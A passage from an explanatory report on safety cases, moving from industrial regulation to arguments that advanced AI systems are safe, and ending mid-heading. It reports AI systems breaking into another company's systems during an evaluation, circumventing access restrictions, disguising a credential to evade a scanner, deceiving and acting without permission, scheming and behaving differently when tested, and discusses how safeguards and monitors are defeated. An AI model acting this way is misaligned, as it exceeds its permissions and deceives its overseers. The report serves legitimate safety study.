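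These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and they do not fully answer Leveson's criticism. A company following a list of rules also wants to pass, but it has less choice of evidence, because a rule such as one requiring a shut-off valve on a riser is either met or not. A company writing a safety case chooses the claims, tests and assumptions, so bias can enter in more places. The problem is probably worst for claims that could draw on many kinds of evidence, some favourable and some not, and least serious where one measurement can settle the claim.

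### Reviewers who see only the file

Leveson also worries that a regulator's inspectors may adopt the author's way of thinking when they read an argument from beginning to end, although they should be acting as adversaries. The author also selects the material they start with, and can hide a known hazard as well as miss an unknown one.

In a 2008 article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises, Tim Kelly of York described how this can happen. An author writes in one box of a diagram that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and cites the hazard log as evidence. The claim looks neat, and a busy reviewer may never read the log. In BAE's log, 40% of the entries were still open. Kelly also warned that coloured, hyperlinked diagrams can distract reviewers from judging the reasoning.

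Auditors may not catch an inadequate safety case. Major Holden, a former railway inspector whose evidence Lord Cullen quoted and Haddon-Cave later drew on, said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He said auditors compared the operator's conduct with the accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

Independent challenge is the obvious remedy, but appointing an independent adviser is not enough. QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod's safety case and didn't read the reports. An effective reviewer needs the skill to criticise the argument, which Kelly thought organisations often overlooked, and information that the safety case's author does not control. Britain's nuclear inspectors get such information from site visits. A reviewer of the Nimrod's safety case could have looked inside the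 dry bay and seen that it had no fire suppression system.

### Shorter cases written by the operator

Haddon-Cave thought much of the trouble came from who wrote safety cases and for whom. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft type they were writing about. Long reports helped justify the invoice and gave the work what he called a "thud factor". The reports often gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. People at RAF Kinloss, where crews operated the Nimrod, did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

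He recommended that the ministry write its own cases, make them shorter and more relevant, and call them "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong. He also wanted an independent airworthiness authority. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority but, according to Feakins and colleagues, reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases. Its manual still uses the term "safety case" and puts the duty on the people accountable for the risk to life when the aircraft flies.

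Change has been slow. The new authority's own audits found that people in military aviation still understood the method poorly, especially when buying new aircraft. Too often the safety case was a collection of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The ministry has since added a tool that compares safety cases for large, complex systems with an ideal one and identifies the gaps, according to ASEMS. The tool could help authors notice missing parts, but a structurally complete safety case can still contain false statements, as the Nimrod's did.

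Shorter safety cases help only if the right people write and use them. A two-page case by a consultant who had never seen the aircraft would still have been wrong about the duct. The strongest argument for having the operator own the case is that crews and mechanics knew about the hot duct and the leaking couplings, and their lives depended on both. But they may get used to a danger they see every day, so outsiders still need to challenge their judgment. Timing also matters, because engineers sometimes write the case after the design is final, when an honest answer would mean an expensive redesign and an excuse would cost less. Kelly described this as the "apologetic" safety case.

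### Steinzor's argument against importing the method

After the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission criticised the American offshore regulator's prescriptive rules. Hopkins recounts in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that the commission heard evidence about British and Norwegian regulation and recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case for individual facilities. He notes that many Australian jurisdictions already used safety cases for hazardous industries.

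Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed the idea. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she pointed out that the regulator had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf. She argued that even a minimally effective safety case regime would need orders of magnitude more inspectors, which she thought unlikely in the political climate in Washington. Each inspector had about 60 facilities, and even after a tenfold increase in staff would have had to judge the safety arguments for about six.

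A shortage of inspectors weakens prescriptive regulation too, but less, because checking a valve takes less time and training than judging a risk analysis. Operators, rather than taxpayers, can pay for the inspectors, as Britain's nuclear operators do, but Congress would still have to agree to charge them, and the agency would have to find the experts. Steinzor's objection is therefore strong as advice to a government that does not intend to pay for a capable regulator, but weaker as an objection to safety cases themselves.

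She also objected to secrecy. In the British offshore system, only company officials, regulators and, in some circumstances, workers' representatives may see the whole safety case. Residents, researchers and journalists therefore cannot look for errors that inspectors missed, and she considered this contrary to American law. Some wider access is possible even in defence, where under the ministry's guidance other departments, regulators and authorised public representatives should generally be able to inspect unclassified safety documents. A legislature could also require companies to publish a version without trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. The regulator would have to approve what they removed, because companies would have a reason to leave out embarrassing material too.

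Steinzor's remaining legal objection was that Britain tolerates levels of risk that American law does not. The United States could avoid that conflict by requiring safety cases to meet its own standards, because using safety cases does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Her most damaging evidence was a British study suggesting alarming neglect of the physical equipment that protects people on North Sea installations. Requiring operators to describe their safety equipment in a safety case evidently did not ensure that they maintained it.

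### Conditions the better cases share

When supporters call safety cases a success, they most often have British nuclear power and offshore oil in mind. Nobody can say how much of these industries' safety records is due to safety cases, so what the two have in common is at best a clue to when the method works.

Both industries deal mostly with known physics. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst or how far a gas cloud may spread, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation. HSE found that poor safety cases often dealt badly with software and human behaviour, where reviewers have less theory to check an argument against. Both industries also have accident and failure data, so a reviewer can compare a claimed leak rate with the number of leaks recorded.

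Nuclear and offshore regulators have decades of experience and, most importantly, can stop an operator by withholding consent at a nuclear hold point or refusing to accept an offshore safety case. This power gives companies a reason to find faults before the regulator does, even if it also makes some nuclear safety cases overly cautious.

The Nimrod's safety case needed no new science to show that fuel near a hot duct could catch fire, and it could draw on years of leak repairs. But the ministry owned the aircraft, paid for the safety case and approved it, and no independent regulator could ground the fleet until the open hazards were closed. Well-understood physics and plentiful data did not make up for the lack of an outside check. AI developers may understand their systems less well or have less data, so they would need an outside check at least as strong as the Nimrod did.

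## Arguments that an advanced AI system is safe

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four categories, which much of the later work still uses. It illustrates them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may say that the diamond is secure (deference).

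An inability argument is that an AI model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause one, but measures around it prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably behaves as intended, although it could do great harm. In a deference argument, the evidence is a safety assessment by another AI system whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's.

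Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the families in that order as models became more capable. They put deference last because someone must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy, and they thought the systems of 2024 fell far short of that. They rated sixteen sample arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three.

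Their safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Their example of an acceptable limit was a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period for which the developer has permission to run the system. If that period were a year, the limit would be 100 times looser than the one ONR applies to accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people. They recommended lower limits for worse outcomes.

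Later researchers mostly developed a single argument from one family in detail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability case based on capability "red lines" that a model must not cross, but did not claim that such a case would be sound. A fuller inability template followed a month later, and sketches of a safeguard argument and a trustworthiness argument came out in May 2025. Lee and colleagues have since catalogued the types of claim and argument used in safety cases.

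The control family of arguments covers both people who misuse a model and a model that acts against its developer. Here, "safeguard arguments" are those that deal with misuse. Arguments about a model acting against its developer rely on external restraints such as isolation and monitoring.

### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. They chose an argument from inability because it was the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers were already relying on it, often without stating it explicitly.

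The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical limit for "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could reliably test a model against one. They also left it to others to decide how much risk the benefits of AI would justify.

The argument starts with a threat model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power network. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Such a gain is usually called uplift.

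A developer can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues propose that it test at least the easiest ones. They reason that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This inference is less reliable for AI models than for people, who usually learn easy things first, because AI models can fail at tasks people find simple and succeed at tasks they find hard. A developer should therefore test some of the difficult combinations too.

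Threat models also cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. The template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case and, in an emergency, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters for this part of the argument. The harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that earns money. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network), it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

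The developer next identifies the harmful tasks within the threat model. The attacker has to find a weakness in the target's software and then exploit it, so the developer has to test the model for both skills. Nobody can safely run the test on a real power network, so the developer uses proxy tests, which are safe tasks meant to show whether the model could do the dangerous ones. In this template, the proxy tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

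The scores mean little without a comparison. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks using only internet search. In a hypothetical example, non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices 40%. If non-experts solve 20% with the model's help, they have improved but are still well below the apprentices. If they solve 38%, they are still below the apprentices and the safety claim holds, but a small improvement in how people use the model could make it false. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of each task to see how far the model is from the dangerous level.

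The proxy tests could be misleading for several reasons. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Under the template, outsiders would check the choice of tasks, or the company would follow a common standard for choosing them. A model with mediocre scores on finding weaknesses and on exploiting them may also do better at a whole attack than either score suggests, because the skills may combine. And volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as a criminal would.

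Evaluators can test a model by letting people use it in conversation or by building an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps by itself. They need to do both, since a skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker. A low score is evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the evaluators drew out its best performance. Goemans and colleagues expect them to try many prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, and train the model further (fine-tune it) on examples of successful attacks. They should stop only when they know of no other technique likely to improve the score much.

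A hostile state might still fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen. The evaluators' own fine-tuning can also fail for technical reasons, for example if the examples teach a method that doesn't suit the model, or the model might underperform on purpose. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the assumptions behind using fine-tuning to test ability were "currently not well understood".

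If every step holds, the developer can conclude that the model does not give the non-expert a dangerous amount of help and, by way of the other threat models, that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template treats each claim as either true or false, although developers will be more confident in some claims than in others. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims, which would at least make such a weakness visible. They also acknowledge that the template measures whether a model makes attackers more skilful, but not whether it lets them carry out more attacks, for example by targeting a hundred companies at once.

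### Why developers can no longer use it for cyber risk

The claim that an AI system lacks a capability is hard to prove, because a better prompt might have worked even where hundreds of tests failed. One clear success disproves the claim, and tests of the leading models have produced such successes.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability" and imposed its strictest security requirements on work involving them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 1 September the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The question in the template is whether a model can turn a non-expert into an apprentice,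 and a model at the Critical level is far beyond that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

Developers can't easily train out a system's ability to exploit security flaws, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Developers also sell that skill. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, which the company announced as a cybersecurity agent on 5 November 2026. No developer could credibly argue that such a product is safe because it lacks cybersecurity skill.

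Clymer and colleagues had predicted this in general terms. They rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak for more capable systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers can still use the argument for smaller models, and for harms that a leading model can't cause. For cyber risk from the leading models, a developer has to concede that the model has the ability and argue that it is safe for other reasons.

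### Safeguards against misuse

In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model could help someone do serious harm but claims that safeguards will stop them. These may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using software to block dangerous answers, and banning suspicious accounts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for two kinds of safety case about misuse. The first is based on the model's inability to help someone do serious harm, and the second is based on safeguards, for use once a model has dangerous capabilities.

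Developers usually test safeguards by hiring a red team, a group of people who try to defeat them. A regulator can't judge whether a model is safe to release just from a report that the red team broke its safeguards six times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to show how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to argue that its model is safe. The argument's top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a particular large-scale harm above a set threshold.

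The hypothetical developer measures how much effort the red team needs to get forbidden help from the model. It uses that figure in a numerical model of misuse to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much risk the rest would pose. It then compares the remaining risk with the threshold. The developer keeps testing after release and updates the estimate as people find new ways around the safeguards.

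The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to use a model to plan a mass killing, that none could succeed without it, and that one in 10,000 would succeed if the model gave them all the help they wanted. If getting round the safeguards takes 300 hours and only 1% of the people persist that long, the expected number of attacks is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years, which is below the developer's limit of 0.002 a year.

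Then somebody finds a trick that cuts the work to 30 hours, and 10% now persist. The rate rises to 0.01 a year, five times the limit. If the developer fixes the problem within a month, the average over the year is 0.00175, which is within the limit, but if the fix takes two months, the average is 0.0025, which exceeds it. A safeguard case therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs failures as well as on how good the safeguards are at release. The example case assumes a one-month reaction time, which is explicitly an arbitrary placeholder.

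The method gives a reviewer definite numbers to challenge, unlike OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But red-teaming supplies only one of those numbers, and there are very few cases of mass killing from which to estimate the others, such as how long attackers would persist. The red-teaming estimate of the effort needed to beat the safeguards is also open to doubt, because hired testers may be less determined or less skilled than a terrorist. That effort can also drop without warning. The first person to beat the safeguards may need 300 hours, but if that person publishes the technique, everyone else may need ten minutes.

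The comparison between two sets of safeguards is more reliable than the estimate of absolute risk. In the example, the trick makes an attack ten times as likely whether 100 people or 10,000 would try one. A regulator could require a repair based on the comparison even if it did not believe the estimate of one attack in a thousand years.

These arguments assume that people can reach the model only through the developer's service. Clymer and colleagues say that any control argument requires secure weights, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the blocking software and train it to stop refusing. A developer that publishes its weights can base a control argument only on whatever resistance it can build into the model itself.

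Cyber risk is hard to safeguard against because a company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask the same question. The safeguard fails if the model answers the criminal, but refusing everyone who asks would deprive defenders of a useful tool. A developer could check customers' identities and give full access only to approved customers. Its safety case would then need evidence that the checks work and that approved customers' accounts are secure.

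### Trusting the model itself

A trustworthiness argument claims that a model could cause a catastrophe but won't. In the outline by Clymer and colleagues, the developer tests the model in many situations and finds that it always behaves in a way that rules out a catastrophe, such as following the developer's rules. The developer then argues that the model will keep behaving that way once deployed.

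It is difficult to show that a model will behave as well in deployment as it did in tests. Millions of users may try much harder than the testers did to provoke bad behaviour, and some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may be too rare to come up in tests. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million requests, a million test requests have a 90% chance of producing no failures, but a billion requests from users would produce about 100.

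Clymer and colleagues outline two ways to fill this gap. A developer could argue that its model would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and then show that it isn't. Or it could argue that the model internally represents whether an action is safe, and that researchers can read this information from inside the network. They thought both arguments would probably need fundamental research advances. Models that behave differently when they detect a test make the first argument harder to support.

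Tests can still show that a model is not trustworthy. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety case claiming that the model was reliably honest would have failed on those results, though better results alone would not have proved the claim.

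*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a detailed attempt at a trustworthiness argument for future AI systems that match or exceed people at many tasks, so that people can no longer easily judge whether the systems' work is right. It relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge and the winner is rewarded. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

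The sketch is about a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and wants to claim that the agent will not cause serious harm through sabotage. This claim depends on four premises.

| Premise | What could make it false | Is it still a research problem? |
|---|---|---|
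| The agent has become good at debating | During training, the agent may never try some of the best strategies, so training cannot reward them | Yes. Developers need a way to guarantee that training explores enough |
| An agent that is good at debating is mostly honest | A dishonest debater may hide a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to check, or exploit the judge's mistakes | Yes. Researchers need rules of debate under which honesty wins, and evidence about human judges |
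| The agent will not become much less honest in use | New tasks may change its behaviour | Yes. The sketch relies on continued training during use, which must correct the agent before it does harm |
| The company's work can tolerate some dishonest answers | A few well-chosen false results may be enough to cause serious harm | Partly. The company can choose the work, but someone must establish how many errors it can absorb |

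The second premise matters most, because the others are of little use if a skilled liar can win. The fourth limits which uses the argument could support. A research project can often recover from a false result if somebody repeats the experiment later, but an agent that controls a weapon or a power network might cause a disaster with one bad action. Even if researchers solved the first three problems, the sketch would not show that an agent was safe in those jobs.

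The sketch describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques", so a regulator could not use it to approve a system. But writing it exposed gaps in the research, and the AI Security Institute used it as the basis for the part of its research agenda that covers alignment (the extent to which a model does what its developers intend).

### The system around the model

All these arguments are about what a model can or will do, and they cover a small number of catastrophes. Researchers at the University of York think this is too narrow. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, McDermid and colleagues, starts instead with the whole system in which the model is used, including the people who work with it and those it affects.

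BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness, which may conflict with it. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts, so that a reader can trace a claim about patients or passengers to the evidence about the model. A grounded case follows established safety practice, in which hazards depend on the setting and greater risks require stronger evidence. The approach builds on York's earlier methods, including SACE, which the glovebox team used, and AMLAS, which covers machine-learning components.

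A hospital might use a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. Even if the developer has shown that the model will not help anyone make a weapon, and the model is entirely honest, it could leave an allergy out of a summary. Whether the patient comes to harm would then depend on whether the doctor still reads the full notes, whether the pharmacy has a separate check and how busy the ward is. If the model makes more mistakes with notes written by doctors whose first language isn't English, those doctors' patients will bear more of the risk. None of the arguments for inability, safeguards or trustworthiness would reveal these risks, but a safety case that follows the York model would have to address all of them.

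Clymer and colleagues start from what they call the macrosystem, which includes the models, other software and the people who review flagged answers. They ask developers to examine how its parts interact, but only to find ways the interactions could cause a catastrophe. York also considers ordinary harms, and who bears the risk and who benefits. Feakins and colleagues criticise the later work built on Clymer's families of arguments for neglecting hazards that arise over the whole life of a system.

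A whole-system safety case requires a system with a definite use. A hospital can describe the wards where it uses a model, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the settings where people will use it and can't write a case for each. It would be sensible for the developer to address catastrophic risks, which arise wherever the model is used, and for each organisation using the model to address the risks in its own setting. The hospital would then need the developer's evidence on how often the model omits important facts, which the developer may not want to share.

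### What developers have written and promised

The templates and sketches above are about hypothetical or unspecified models. Most of what AI companies have published on the subject consists not of safety cases for real models but of descriptions of how the company makes its decisions and safety frameworks that promise a safety case or something like it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

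OpenAI has said the most about safety cases recently, after problems with its models. In August 2026, following the Hugging Face attack, it put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's scores shape its behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, then announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. He also said that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough.

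On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which say that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

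According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for several kinds of evidence. People and AI agents should check the training data, and the scoring should penalise a model that exploits a flaw in a task to win points. Developers should measure whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which a run must stop. They should also attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The automatic scorers should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earned points for its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that scores well and hide what it is really doing.

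The guidelines also call for recorded dissent, including "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly wrong and explain why. Mowshowitz says the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve a run. The company should also record the residual risks, have a way to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and refer more serious incidents to more senior people. After an incident, it should look for the root cause and publish its findings.

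A pre-mortem is a good way to find defeaters, but it would be more useful if the company also had to answer each objection before approval, as Bloomfield and colleagues require for any safety case. Otherwise the company may record a dissent and go ahead with the run without answering it.

The guidelines are closer to a list of good measures than to an argument. A developer could carry out every measure without explaining why together they make a run safe enough, or what "safe enough" means. Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like the board and technical staff to have a veto, and he wants the company to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if it is blocked. Counting blocked attempts would also provide more evidence, because they are likely to be far more common than successful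 ones. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external use of the finished model.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, listed safety cases among the processes the company had newly introduced. It also describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to release. These reviews resemble the hold points at a nuclear site, except that the company gives itself consent to proceed. The statement is not itself a safety case, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the quality of the company's safety arguments.

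Outsiders are getting some access. Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and examine four claims:

- training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions
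- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- the models have not attempted it in use inside the company
- monitoring of their reasoning would reveal it

These would make good sub-claims in a trustworthiness argument, and people outside a developer rarely get to test such claims with access to training data and unreleased models. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

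In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The non-binding proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear licensing does.

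The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The framework extends the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The company itself decides whether the safety case is good enough.

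Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three sketches in 2024 of what parts of a safety case for a more dangerous model might look like. The February 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies on Risk Reports about its models and on roadmaps for improving safety, and drops a promise to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Without such a lead, Anthropic could therefore continue development even after finding that its safety argument had failed.

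Anthropic has published something close to a real safety case. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4, posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The report set out its reasoning for outsiders to criticise, and METR reviewed it. But Anthropic published it in October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, so the release did not depend on it.

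## How much the evidence about AI systems can prove

Most arguments that an advanced AI system is safe rely partly on tests. Even if a model passes every test, statistics limits what a developer can conclude, and several assumptions behind the statistics do not hold for AI models.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing on every request. Suppose also that the requests are independent, so the result of one doesn't help to predict the next. The chance that the model passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, testers look for the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

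(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With ten million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean tests. The nuclear industry's target of 29 weld defects found out of 29 follows from the same formula.

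The true failure rate may be far below 3/n, but the tests alone cannot show that. If the system fails one test, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. Retraining the model to remove the failure changes the system, so strictly speaking the developer has to start counting again.

Tests of AI models are also rarely independent. A set of 3,000 tests might consist of 30 scenarios, each worded in 100 ways. If the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the developer has effectively run only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%.

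Comparing two models takes much less testing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. If Astra failed as often as Sol, its chance of passing even ten independent cases in a row would be about 1 in 700. Astra is therefore almost certainly better on this test, but how low its failure rate must be depends on the number of cases. A hundred cases without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 10,000 with a rate as high as 0.03%. The September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

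### How doubts add up

In the example for the cyber inability template, ten independent claims at 95% each have about a 60% chance of all being true. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developer would have to be about 99.5% confident in each. With 100 claims at 95%, the chance that all are true falls to 0.6%.

Real claims often share assumptions, so the chance that all ten are true may be higher or lower than 60%. If the same mistake would make all ten claims false, and nothing else would, that chance is 95%. If only one claim can be false at a time, the ten 5% chances of error add up to 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that all ten are true. A reviewer therefore has to find out which claims depend on the same things, as well as how much confidence each claim deserves.

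The 60% is the chance that every claim in the argument is true. This differs from the chance that the system is safe, because a safe system can have a bad safety case. A 95% figure can also mean different things. In testing, it means that the procedure would pass a system whose failure rate is above the limit at most 5% of the time. An expert's 95% confidence that the tests resemble real use is a personal judgement. Multiplying the two figures produces a number that looks more precise than it is.

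A developer can compensate for a weak argument by adding another that does not depend on it. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is. But arguments about AI are often not independent. A developer might argue both that its model lacks a dangerous skill and that monitors would catch any attempt to use it. If the model can recognise tests and behave differently in them, the evidence for both claims may be misleading.

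### When real use differs from the tests

Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change sharply with its size, its instructions or further training. Testers may also have no agreed right answer to check the model's output against. In that case, they infer safety by comparing the model with people or existing systems that nobody has formally certified.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had trained it to work alone for very long periods and gave access to a limited number of staff. In one session, the company told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the task's instructions asked for publication on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions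 on its external access, whereas earlier models had given up. In another session, it disguised a login credential to get past an automatic scanner.

A ten-minute test could have missed the first problem, and checking each action separately could have missed the second. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a few of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is reasonable evidence that the company dealt with the problems it had seen, but much weaker evidence about other problems, because both the new tests and the replays came from known failures. OpenAI similarly concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

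### When tests underestimate a model

An inability argument requires drawing out a model's best performance, and ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, shows how difficult that is. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks were impossible because nobody could attack the software through the specified flaw. Failure on those tasks provides no evidence about a model's ability.

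ExploitGym was also meant to test each agent alone. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own task to run experiments that gave the others information. Individual scores could not have measured what several hundred agents could do as a group. OpenAI reports that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the attack, so an evaluation with less reasoning might have made the same model look harmless.

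### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then tested whether the models still took covert actions. Feakins and colleagues report that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and OpenAI and Apollo Research found that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, itself made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

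In a hypothetical example, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean results provide evidence about how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. Its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 1 in 100, ten times the rate the testers would calculate from all 3,000 results. If it recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence about ordinary use.

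Developers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know how many tests a model recognises. OpenAI counts how often a model reasons in writing about its own grading or monitoring, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. The count is therefore a minimum, and it could fall either because the model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions them less.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were in an evaluation, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

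### Astra is harder to monitor

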